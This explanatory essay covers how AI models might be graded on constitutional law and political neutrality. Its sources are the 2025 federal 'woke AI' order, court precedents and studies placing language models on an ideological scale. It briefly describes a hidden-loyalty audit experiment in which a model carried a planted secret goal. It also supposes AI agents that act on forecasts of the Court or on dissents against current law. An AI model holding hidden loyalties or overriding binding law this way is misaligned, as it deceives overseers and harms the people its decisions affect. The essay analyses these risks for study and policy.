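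For AI models, the closest federal counterpart to these tests concerns political neutrality rather than the Constitution. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means that a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, means that models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant their responses toward ideological dogmas.

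The second principle also forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's responses, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Disclosing a slant may therefore satisfy that part of the rule, but the model must still be a neutral tool.

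The only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines broadly, including the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Officials might disagree about whether a model that explained either idea sympathetically was biased or informative. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. But the rule covers every ideological dogma, including conservative ones.

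The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The memo sets no questions, answer key or pass mark. Each agency judges compliance mainly from documents and complaints:

- Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased responses.
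- An agency that wants more assurance may ask for system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests. One suggested method is to give the model matched pairs of political prompts and compare the responses.
- If an agency finds a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its requirements there too.

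Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that designs its own bias test chooses the topics, the wording and what counts as balanced, as companies already do in their own tests of even-handedness. But the memo lets agencies ask for the method as well as the results, so an agency with enough expertise could spot an easy test.

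Frazier and Reddie (2026) report in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* that by July 2026 the agencies still had no standard way to evaluate models under the order. They cite *Washington Post* tests in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of its answers. Frazier and Reddie say it is unclear how much slant would disqualify a model. McMullan and Frazier report that a member of Congress has introduced a similar bill and that another has passed the Iowa House.

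The both-sides model would satisfy the order. But to get it through the sample test, its developer would have to train it to take the conservative side in at least ten disputes, which looks a lot like intentionally encoding a partisan judgment. Unless it changed the answer key, a government that adopted both the order and the test would be penalizing vendors for doing what it asked.

### Regulating a model's values and buying them

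McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment is an obstacle to a government telling companies what values their models should have, because the documents in which companies set out those values express the views of the people who write them. They imagine a law that requires developers to forbid "wokeness" in these documents and to certify their models as biased or unbiased on a government benchmark.

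McMullan and Frazier object that the law would regulate speech according to its content, which the Supreme Court treats as presumptively unconstitutional, and would put the government's words into a company's own document. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. A federal appeals court later rejected a rule that made manufacturers say whether their products were "conflict free". McMullan and Frazier consider "non-biased" at least as ideological a label.

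The government could reply that these documents are closer to computer code than to newspapers, since developers use them in training. McMullan and Frazier accept this for the more functional passages, such as instructions to be careful with medical advice, but think it fails for passages on honesty or whistleblowing, where companies have made different moral choices. They note that few lawyers have studied the question, so their argument is a forecast of what courts might do.

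A government has more freedom when it buys a model. McMullan and Frazier cite *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects didn't counsel patients about abortion. By the same reasoning, an agency may decline a model whose values don't meet its specifications. The executive order relies on this theory, which is sensible because an agency that needs a neutral assistant shouldn't have to buy a partisan one.

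*Cole* shows that paying for something doesn't remove every limit on a government, since a state may not make a job depend on an employee's political beliefs. But a model on a government computer is a tool doing government work, not a person with a life outside the office. The comparison is closer when a developer sells the same model to everyone, because changing it to win a federal contract would also change what the public gets. Vendors can sometimes avoid that by giving the government's copy its own instructions, which Vought's memo treats as a useful control.

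McMullan and Frazier think rules about conduct are the most likely to survive in court. For example, a government could require AI agents to carry out contracts in good faith and leave developers to work out how. Such rules fit the original purpose of law-following AI better than a list of approved verdicts does.

### Bias in the government's own favor

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that buyers normally have good reason to inspect a product, but not when its bias favors them. Federal agencies want to know whether a model secretly serves its developer or a foreign state. Executive branch officials have much less reason to check whether a model serves the executive branch, and every institution now in a position to evaluate the leading models belongs to that branch.

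A company could slant its model to please officials without being ordered to. The executive branch awards contracts, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law, and a company that depends on these decisions can guess what officials would like. In 2025, the Pentagon alone signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The commentary's example of government pressure comes from the Biden administration, which pushed social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

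This is an argument about incentives, and the commentary doesn't report a case of a model secretly trained to favor an administration. Such a case would be hard to find. In one experiment the commentary describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to uncover it. Only teams with access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Vought's memo tells agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable, which protects trade secrets but leaves most agencies able only to question the model. Matched political prompts can expose an open slant but would probably miss a model that favored the president only in certain investigations.

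The foundation wants Congress to give the job to an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But when the president's party controls Congress, congressional leaders may not be eager to find bias in the president's favor.

Frazier and Reddie would take the answers from the public instead. A federal commission would write secret test scenarios, and panels of citizens chosen by lot would study the facts and arguments before giving verdicts and reasons. Models would score well by reaching similar conclusions for similar reasons. No party could pack a randomly chosen panel, although it could try to influence the commission. Frazier and Reddie admit that a model would also earn points for copying the public's mistakes. On abortion and firearms, where they don't expect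 a single public view, they would test whether a model can present the competing arguments fairly.

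## The Supreme Court's current majority as the answer key

An examiner can grade the 20 questions with disputed answers by counting as correct whatever the current majority of the Supreme Court has held.

### The case for following the Court

In January 2025, President Trump signed an order denying automatic citizenship to many children born in the United States whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily. The Supreme Court ruled against the order in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), holding that the Fourteenth Amendment makes these children citizens at birth.

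Suppose an AI agent that handles passport applications finds the dissents more convincing and denies a passport to a baby born in Texas to two foreign students. Even if its legal reasoning is excellent, it has refused a passport to someone who is a citizen under current law. A president who lost in court could get much the same result by deploying agents that agreed with the dissenters.

Lower-court judges work under the same constraint. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. A statute let the president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump cited none of these. The Supreme Court had upheld this restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Later decisions had weakened *Humphrey's* but had not overruled it, so the district court followed it and ruled for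 Slaughter.

The Supreme Court then overruled *Humphrey's* in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that precedent has the least force in constitutional cases, where "only we may readily fix our own mistakes". If the Court misreads a statute, Congress can rewrite it, but amending the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. If lower courts or AI agents could also correct the Court's mistakes, the Constitution would mean different things in different offices.

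Using the Court's majority as the answer key also has practical advantages. The Court publishes its opinions, so a developer who loses a point can check the grading against them. The examiner doesn't have to pick a panel of experts and defend the choice. And elected presidents nominated the justices, which gives the Court a better claim to legitimacy than most examiners have.

The duty of officials outside the courts is less clear. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the justices unanimously told Arkansas officials that the ruling against segregated schools bound them, even though they hadn't been parties to that case. Abraham Lincoln had taken a narrower view of *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to the descendants of slaves. He accepted that the decision bound the parties, but not that it settled policy for the whole country. Some scholars still defend that position for presidents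 and members of Congress, but it would be odd to extend it to an AI agent in a passport office.

### Four questions that look like one

Supreme Court holdings are a good guide to what an agent should do, but they may not be the right answer to every constitutional question. The test question "May Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will?" could be about what the Court has held, what an official must do now, what the Court would decide next, or what the Constitution means.

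For several months, the answers differed. In July 2025, the district court ordered the government to let Slaughter return to work. On September 22, the Supreme Court put that order on hold in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), with Justice Elena Kagan dissenting, and agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's*. It overruled the precedent on June 29, 2026.

| What the question asks | Answer in October 2025 | Answer in July 2026 |
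|---|---|---|
| What has the Court held? | Congress may protect commissioners (*Humphrey's*) | Congress may not (*Slaughter*) |
| What must FTC staff do now? | Treat Slaughter as removed while the case continues | Treat Slaughter as removed |
| What would the Court decide next? | Probably that Congress may not protect commissioners | Probably that members of most similar agencies lose their protection too |
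| What does the Constitution mean? | Lawyers disagree | Lawyers disagree |

In October 2025, a model could have correctly answered that the law, under the holding, protected Slaughter, or that the staff had a duty to treat her as removed. An examiner who hadn't decided which question to ask could have marked either answer wrong.

Lawyers who supported Slaughter and lawyers who supported Trump could agree on both answers, so an examiner can include them in an answer key without taking a side.

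Asking what a case held works best when the holding plainly covers the facts. Roberts complained that nobody knew how to apply *Humphrey's*, and listed several competing readings of which agencies it protected. *Barbara* involved a similar dispute over *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), which held that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was a citizen. His parents had been living permanently in the United States, and the Trump administration's supporters argued that the holding covered only children of parents who did. Roberts replied that the case's reasoning left no room for such a limit. Before June 2026, an examiner who wrote "What did *Wong Kim Ark* hold about the children of temporary visitors?" would have been presenting a disputed question as a factual one.

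The charge of political conformity is strongest for questions about what the Constitution means. Roberts wrote that *Slaughter* was "not a close case", but three justices dissented, and the Court had unanimously ruled the other way in 1935. Lawyers who held the dissenters' view on June 28 had no new constitutional text to consider on June 30. They had learned what the Court would do and what officials must now accept, but they could still think the majority was mistaken. A grader who used the majority's rulings as the answer key would mark a model wrong for holding that same view.

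### Predicting the Court

Participants in the August 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed having agents predict what a court would do. O'Keefe and colleagues call this "judgment prediction" and describe it as a crucial task for such agents, but not enough, because the legal system also expects people to explain their conclusions.

Forecasts need to be graded differently, since even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong. One common method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that in October 2025 gave Trump an 80% chance of winning *Slaughter* would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one that gave him a 30% chance would score 0.49.

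The examiner has to wait for the decisions, however, and can score forecasts only on the cases the Court chooses to hear. The written opinions are also imperfect material to learn from because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, judges often deliberately leave out parts of the reasoning behind a decision. Even legal experts, who know this, find the Court hard to forecast.

It is also unclear when an agent should act on a forecast. Suppose the White House had asked an AI agent to process Slaughter's dismissal in March 2025. An agent that followed existing law would have refused, because the statute forbade the dismissal and *Humphrey's* upheld the statute, while one that followed a forecast of the Supreme Court might have processed it. The Court would have agreed with the second agent 15 months later.

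People sometimes break a rule to challenge it, and the Court would have fewer chances to correct its mistakes if nobody did. But an agent that is allowed to ignore any precedent it expects the Court to overrule can excuse a lot of lawbreaking, especially if it is overconfident in its forecasts. For an agent in a sensitive government job, it seems safer to follow the existing holding and tell its supervisors that the holding may not last. An examiner who wants this behavior should ask separately what the agent must do now and how it expects the Court to rule.

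### Textualist or purposivist?

When no court has answered a legal question, an agent needs a method of interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist or a purposivist. A textualist follows the ordinary meaning of a law's words, while a purposivist gives more weight to what the lawmakers were trying to achieve. A textualist may conclude that the ban on vehicles in the park covers Fuller's memorial truck, but a purposivist may think nobody meant to ban memorials.

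The workshop report leaves this as a choice that developers have to make explicitly. The choice matters more for AI than for one judge because thousands of copies of an agent could apply the same method automatically.

A developer who trains a model to match the Supreme Court's holdings is still choosing a method of constitutional interpretation. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, describes the present Court as largely originalist and textualist, so the model would probably learn some of that method too.

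Originalism doesn't reliably produce the Court's verdicts. In *Barbara*, the majority and the dissenters both appealed to the original meaning of the Citizenship Clause and reached opposite conclusions. An examiner who adopted originalism would still have to decide which side's reading was correct.

### When the correct answer changes

An answer key based on the views of the Supreme Court's majority at the time would have changed between 2021 and 2026 on abortion, university admissions and the president's power to fire officials, even though the Constitution's text on these subjects did not change.

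| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Vote to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a state ban abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb? | No, from 1973 | Yes, from June 24, 2022 (*Dobbs*) | 5–4 on overruling *Roe v. Wade* |
| May a university count an applicant's race as a factor in admission? | Yes, within limits, from 1978 | No, from June 29, 2023 (*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*) | 6–3, or 6–2 in Harvard's own case, where one justice took no part |
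| May Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will? | Yes, from 1935 | No, from June 29, 2026 (*Slaughter*) | 6–3 |

Both columns correctly record which rules were in force on their dates, but they are hard to defend together as accounts of what the Constitution means. In *Dobbs*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that *Roe* was "egregiously wrong from the start". An answer key based on the Court's rulings would have rewarded the wrong answer about abortion for 49 years if Alito was right, or since 2022 if the dissenters were right. A living constitutionalist might say that the correct application of the Constitution can change as society does, but the *Dobbs* majority didn't claim that this had happened.

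Appointments often explain when the Court overrules a precedent. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights, died in September 2020, and Trump appointed Amy Coney Barrett to replace her. Less than two years later, Barrett was one of the five justices who voted to overrule *Roe*. If Ginsburg had lived until Joe Biden took office, the vote would probably have gone the other way and the correct answer in the key would still be "no". One judge's health seems a poor basis for deciding whether an AI model understands the Constitution.

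Some dissents also become law. Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation on trains. The Court rejected segregation in public schools in 1954. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone, arguing that the president must control all executive power and that the majority had swept *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". Roberts cited that dissent in *Slaughter*. A model that agreed with Scalia about the FTC would be marked correct now, after 38 years in which the same answer would have been marked wrong.

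A test that treats dissent as a failure of constitutional knowledge would have failed Justice Harlan for his 1896 dissent in Plessy v. Ferguson. Examples like this don't show that dissenters are usually right. Most dissents never become law, and an agent that acted on all of them would be dangerous.

### The voting rights and citizenship decisions

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court considered a map that gave Louisiana a second majority-Black congressional district. Supporters of the map argued that the district was required by Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids voting practices that result in racial discrimination. The Court heard the case in March 2025 but didn't decide it. That June, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Robinson v. Callais*, the justices ordered a second argument, and in August they asked for new briefs on whether intentionally creating such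 a district violates the Fourteenth or Fifteenth Amendment.

The Court decided *Callais* in April 2026, 6–3 along ideological lines, with Alito writing for the majority and Kagan for the dissenters. *Bang, Bang, Bang*, a critical commentary from Stanford Law School, argues that the decision reduced Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to a ban on purposeful discrimination, which the Constitution already forbids. It objects that Congress wrote the word "results" into the statute, a textualist argument against a Court that usually favors textualism.

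The same nine justices decided *Callais* and *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), which held 5–4 that Alabama's map probably violated Section 2. The two cases raised different questions, and the legal standard may not have changed as much as critics think. Still, an examiner who wrote an answer key on voting rights in 2023 would have to revise it now, and could not have predicted that from appointments to the Court.

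In June 2025, the justices ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that district courts generally can't block a policy for the whole country, but they left open whether Trump's citizenship order was constitutional. They answered that question a year later in *Barbara*. Six justices thought the order was unlawful, but only five of them (Roberts, Barrett and the three liberals) held that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The sixth, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought it violated a federal statute, which Congress could change.

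The Court ruled 6–3 that the birthright citizenship order was unlawful and 5–4 that the Constitution forbids it, so the size of the majority behind a test's answer depends on which question the test asks. *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship*, a comment in the California Law Review, argues that text, history, tradition and precedent all favored the majority. Four justices disagreed at least in part. The National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* points out that one changed vote could jeopardize the constitutional ruling.

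An answer key based on the Court's majority favors the liberal side on this question. A conservative model that gave Alito's answer would be marked wrong, as would a liberal model that gave Kagan's answer on *Slaughter*.

### How often the justices split

In the term that ended in the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court split along ideological lines more often than usual. Fritze, in *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power*, counts 58 cases. The justices decided 25 of them unanimously, a share close to the 20-year average of 45%, and in 13 the six conservatives outvoted the three liberals. City Journal, which counts slightly differently, puts these ideological splits at 22.7% of decisions, up from 9% the term before. The average over the five terms from 2020 to 2024 was 13.74%, according to the Court news site SCOTUSblog.

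City Journal rejects the view that the justices vote as politicians, noting that three or four of the Republican appointees dissented in 11 other cases. This is fair evidence against treating the majority as a single bloc. A key drawn from the whole term would therefore be less lopsided than the one in the sample test, though a key drawn from the 13 ideological splits would be just as lopsided.

None of these figures measures how much of constitutional law is in dispute. The Court agrees to hear fewer than 1% of the cases brought to it. Most of the cases it takes are hard, and many concern statutes rather than the Constitution. A unanimous vote also doesn't settle a question permanently, as *Humphrey's* shows.

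City Journal's figures allow a rough experiment in which the nine justices take a test made up of the term's cases, with the majority's decisions as the answer key. Each justice's score would be the share of cases in which that justice voted with the majority.

| Justices | Score | Result with a pass mark of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Kavanaugh | 95 | Pass |
| Barrett | 92 | Pass |
| Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch | 83–86 | Fail |
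| Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson | 67–73 | Fail |

Six of the nine justices would fail a test on the law they had just helped make. These are the three liberals, who would score lowest, and the three most conservative justices. Scores therefore depend more on closeness to the middle of this particular Court than on conservatism.

### A benchmark with a label for overruled cases

If the correct answers change, an examiner needs some way to track them. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,294 plain-language legal claims built from summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases. Each claim is labeled as supported by a valid precedent, refuted by one, or overruled, meaning it was once good law but no longer is. Five hundred of the claims are overruled.

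An AI model wrote the claims. To find the overruled ones, the researchers looked for claims from different cases that were similar in meaning, and used another model to pick out the 1,946 pairs that contradicted each other. The model then compared the dates of the two decisions and judged whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The researchers also checked whether the later decision had an outcome such as "reversed".

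People then checked the claims for the test set and accepted about 90% of the supported and refuted claims but only 74% of the overruled ones, so even finding reliable examples of overruled law is difficult. An attorney who reviewed 50 of the finished claims found no problems.

Putta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. It labeled 60.0% of the 500 test claims correctly. With web search its score fell to 57.4%, partly because the search returned irrelevant cases. Current models would probably do much better, but an overall score can hide the weakness the benchmark was built to find. Only 43 of the test claims are overruled, so a model that missed all of them and got everything else right would score 91.4%.

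Putta and colleagues told the model that wrote the claims to avoid phrases such as "The court found that", so the claims read as plain statements about the law. They then used one sentence to tell the model being tested to judge each claim against Supreme Court decisions. Without that sentence, a claim about abortion or race would seem to be a political question about the model's own opinion rather than a factual one about the Court's decisions.

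The correct labels also depend on the date. Putta and colleagues collected the cases in July 2025, before *Callais* and *Slaughter*. A claim that Congress may protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause would have been labeled "supported" then and "overruled" a year later.

Other changes in the law are harder for the benchmark to catch. In 1980, the Court read Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to require proof of intentional discrimination, and in 1982 Congress rewrote the section to remove that requirement. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that CaseFacts can't label a ruling as overruled when Congress overrode it. The Court also isn't always explicit about whether it has overruled a precedent, so somebody has to read the opinions and decide. The majority in the Harvard case never announced that it was overruling *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the 2003 decision allowing race-conscious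 admissions, although Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that it had done so for all practical purposes.

### The sample test under a Court key

On the sample test, a Court key gives the majority-siding model 100 and the other two models 80, so only the majority-siding model passes.

If the Court reverses itself on 12 of the 20 disputes and the models stay the same, the majority-siding model drops to 88 and fails, while the dissent-siding model rises to 92 and passes. Twelve reversals would probably take many years. After *r* reversals, the majority-siding model scores 100 − *r* and the dissent-siding model scores 80 + *r*, so both pass only when *r* is 10. A majority-siding model that had also missed ten settled questions would fail after one reversal.

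The results change if the examiner rewrites the 20 questions to ask what the Court has held, because all three models answer settled questions correctly.

| What the 20 questions ask | Majority-siding | Dissent-siding | Both-sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Constitution means, today | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| What the Constitution means, after 12 reversals | 88 | 92 | 80 |
| What the Court has held, today | 100 | 100 | 100 |
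| What the Court has held, after 12 reversals | 88 | 88 | 88 |

In the last row, all three models fail because their answers include 12 holdings that the Court has since overruled. That is a good reason to fail them, at least until they are updated, since an agent with outdated information about the law can't be relied on to follow it. Developers can teach the models the new holdings without changing their positions on which justices were right.

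## How models' verdicts compare with the justices' votes

Real models that sided with the dissenters often enough would fail a test whose answer key follows the Court's decisions, just as the dissent-siding model does. The most direct evidence on how often models side with the dissenters comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study that Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues have since extended into 2026. They gave 40 models descriptions of 1,749 cases that the Court decided between 2006 and 2026, and told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge. For most cases the model could answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither".

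### One scale for justices and models

To place the models beside the justices, the researchers used an item-response model. Psychologists developed this kind of statistics for exams, where it estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers (it can also help detect differential item functioning). With votes in place of exam answers, it works like this:

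1. The researchers make a table with a row for each voter (16 justices and 40 models) and a column for each case.
2. They assume that every voter has a position on a line, called *θ*, and that every case has two numbers of its own. One, *β*, measures how sharply the case divides voters at opposite ends of the line. The other, *α*, measures how hard it is for Side A to attract votes from anyone.
3. The chance that a voter picks Side A is Φ(*βθ* − *α*), where Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
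4. A computer estimates the positions and case numbers that fit the table best, along with a range of uncertainty for each.
5. The votes alone don't show which end of the line is conservative, so the researchers fix Antonin Scalia on the positive side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side.

Suppose a case has *β* = 2 and *α* = 0. A voter at +1 picks Side A about 98% of the time, and a voter at −1 picks it about 2% of the time, so a single vote is strong evidence of where the voter stands. If a case has *β* = 0 and *α* = −2, every voter picks Side A about 98% of the time regardless of position, so the vote doesn't help place anyone. Split cases therefore provide nearly all the information used to place voters on the line.

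### Left of Roberts, but close to both camps

All 32 models on the published scale fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and none came near Scalia, Clarence Thomas or Samuel Alito. Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch also sit closer to the center than Roberts on this scale, so a model to the left of Roberts is not necessarily in the liberal camp. GLM 5 Turbo and GPT 5.4 Mini were among the models nearest the center. The models to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, at the liberal end, were small ones such as Llama 3.2 1B, which an agency would be unlikely to trust with sensitive work.

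Aldahoul and colleagues also counted how often each model's verdicts matched each justice's votes. Most models agreed with the Democratic appointees about as often as with the Republican appointees. The researchers attribute this to the many unanimous or nearly unanimous Supreme Court decisions, since in a 9–0 case a model that agrees with one group also agrees with the other.

When the researchers measured consistency, the typical model's votes were split almost evenly between the usual Republican position and the usual Democratic one. They suggest that the political direction of a case is rarely obvious from its description. But the models may also have been guessing. Random guesses would produce the same even split and would probably place a model near the middle of the scale, which is also to the left of Roberts. The even split is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the law.

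How much a leftward lean would lower a model's score depends on which cases the examiner picks. The term that ended in the summer of 2026 had 58 cases, 13 of which split along ideological lines. Suppose two models match the majority in the other 45 cases, but in those 13 one joins the conservatives 40% of the time and the other 60%.

| Test with a Court key | Model that joins the conservatives in 40% of the splits | Model that joins them in 60% |
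|---|---|---|
| All 58 cases | 87% | 91% |
| The 13 ideological splits only | 40% | 60% |

The models' scores differ by about four points on the full set of cases, although a pass mark of 90 still separates them. The difference grows to 20 points when only the cases that split the justices along ideological lines are counted. An examiner who chooses close cases because they seem harder would therefore make the political gap more than four times as wide.

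The answer key would lean less consistently in one political direction if the close cases came from the whole period since 2006. Kennedy often held the deciding vote until he retired in 2018, and he sometimes joined the liberals, as in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which recognized a right to same-sex marriage. A left-leaning model would gain points on *Obergefell* and lose them on *Heller*.

### Forced choices and assigned roles

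The published scale shows only 32 of the 40 models because the researchers left out those that answered "Neither" in more than half the cases. The omitted models are the real ones that most resemble the both-sides model, which would also fail if graded against the Court's decisions. So the finding that every model sits to the left of Roberts covers only models that chose a side in at least half the cases.

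A model told to pretend to be a judge might also imitate the judges it has read about instead of answering as it would as an assistant. The researchers tested different instructions, but on survey questions about policy. Dropping the word "pretend" made only a moderate difference to the answers. When told to answer as a language model, several models refused to take a position. An AI agent in a government office would normally work as itself, so some of these models might give no verdict to grade.

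Of the 1,749 cases, 305 have no recorded votes by individual justices. Most of those 305 are short unsigned orders and rulings on whether to hear a case. The comparison with the justices therefore uses only the other 1,444.

### Models that remember how the case ended

Most of these decisions are famous enough to appear many times in the text that models learn from, so a model may remember who won. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how large this effect can be. They used 110 Supreme Court cases decided up to June 2025, each with one majority opinion and one dissent, and reduced each case to a yes-or-no question on which the two sides disagreed. They then gave ten models from 2026 the facts and the question for each case.

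On average, the models gave the majority's answer 90.9% of the time, compared with the 57.3% that always giving the more common of the two answers would have produced. Claude Opus 5 matched the majority in 96.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 95.2%, while Qwen3.7-Flash, one of the lighter models, matched it in 76.7%. Zheng and colleagues attribute these results mostly to recall. The lighter model's lower score is consistent with that explanation, since larger models usually remember more.

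A model that matched the majority in 91% of the sample test's disputes would get about 18 of the 20 points and pass easily with a score of 98. It would look like the majority-siding model, but for a reason that has little to do with politics. It would have said what the Court held when the examiner had asked what the Constitution means.

This complicates the complaint that such grading tests political conformity. When models are graded against the Court's decisions in well-known past cases, high scores may mostly reflect memory, and a developer could raise them by training a larger model. A political lean would be easier to see in cases the model has never come across.

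It's unclear how much the models' memory of case outcomes affected their votes in Aldahoul and colleagues' study. A model that remembered every outcome would always vote with the majority, and would probably land near the justices most often in the majority, such as Roberts and Kavanaugh. Every model on the scale landed to the left of Roberts, so memory probably doesn't fully explain their placement. But it could have pulled some models toward the middle of the Court and hidden part of their lean.

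Testing models on cases argued after their release avoids the problem. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025, after all four models came out. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures of accuracy overstated their performance. However, Stillwell and Harrington asked the models to predict the Court's decisions rather than give their own verdicts.

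### Where the lean comes from

A company builds a chatbot in two main stages. It first trains a base model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then tunes it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The company can fairly easily change a political lean that comes from the tuning, but it may have to change the training text if the lean comes from there.

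Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three models (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B). They used policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, so this part of their paper isn't about constitutional law. On their scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

The base models were mostly near the center. After tuning, all three moved left, close to the average strong Democrat, at around −2.75. Qwen moved furthest, by 3.4 points. Llama moved only one point because its base version was already on the liberal side. The 2024 survey produced the same pattern. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first.

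Tuning also made the models more consistent. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, about as mixed as the typical voter's or more so, while the tuned versions were as consistent as strong partisans. This suggests that tuning produces much of the lean on policy questions, but the sample was only three older models, and votes on court cases may not shift by the same amount.

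*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the text. It uses 32 Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, from an earlier survey in which between 1,500 and 2,158 people per case said whether they agreed with the Court. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, for example, the Court sided with churches that objected to pandemic limits on gatherings. About 77% of Republicans agreed with the decision, compared with 29% of Democrats.

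The researchers asked eight models about each case 30 times, using six wordings, and recorded how often each model's answers supported the Court. To find out what the models were trained on, they searched five public collections of training text for documents about each case. Another model, Llama 3 70B, rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. People also rated a sample of 80 documents, and their ratings correlated fairly well with Llama's (0.68, where 1 means identical rankings).

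Most of the models' answers followed the training text more closely than they followed public opinion. The clearest result came from two versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training text. Their answers correlated with the opinions in that text at 0.63 and 0.57. For most of the other models, the comparison relied on public collections that only approximate the real training text. The result was less clear for Llama 3 70B, whose answers correlated at 0.53 with a collection similar to its training text and at 0.48 with the views of Democrats, a difference too small to rule out chance.

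The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the cause. Xu and colleagues tested only models that had already been tuned, so their correlations can't show what tuning added. They did look for a link with the tuning data and found none. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, but they used policy surveys, not court cases. The training text may shape a model's judgments of particular cases, while tuning shifts its politics as a whole. Testing this would require giving the same court cases to a model before and after tuning.

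A model can be to the left of the Court without being to the left of the country. The survey that Xu and colleagues drew on found that the Court had become more conservative than the public. But on the election survey, the models were well to the left of the typical voter on most issues, and about half of their positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's.

### Verdicts that change with the prompt

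Comparing a model's verdict with the justices' votes assumes that the model has a verdict. In 2024, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the questions in *Dobbs* and the Harvard admissions case as the law stood on June 1, 2022, before the Court had ruled on either. They asked each question four times, changing the interpretive method in the instructions. Both models gave the same answers.

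| Method named in the prompt | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court end race-conscious admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, described briefly | No | Yes |
| Originalism, with a long description stressing that original meaning is often unclear | Yes | Yes |

The last answer in the table is uncertain because the article's text describes the models as following precedent in both cases under the long description.

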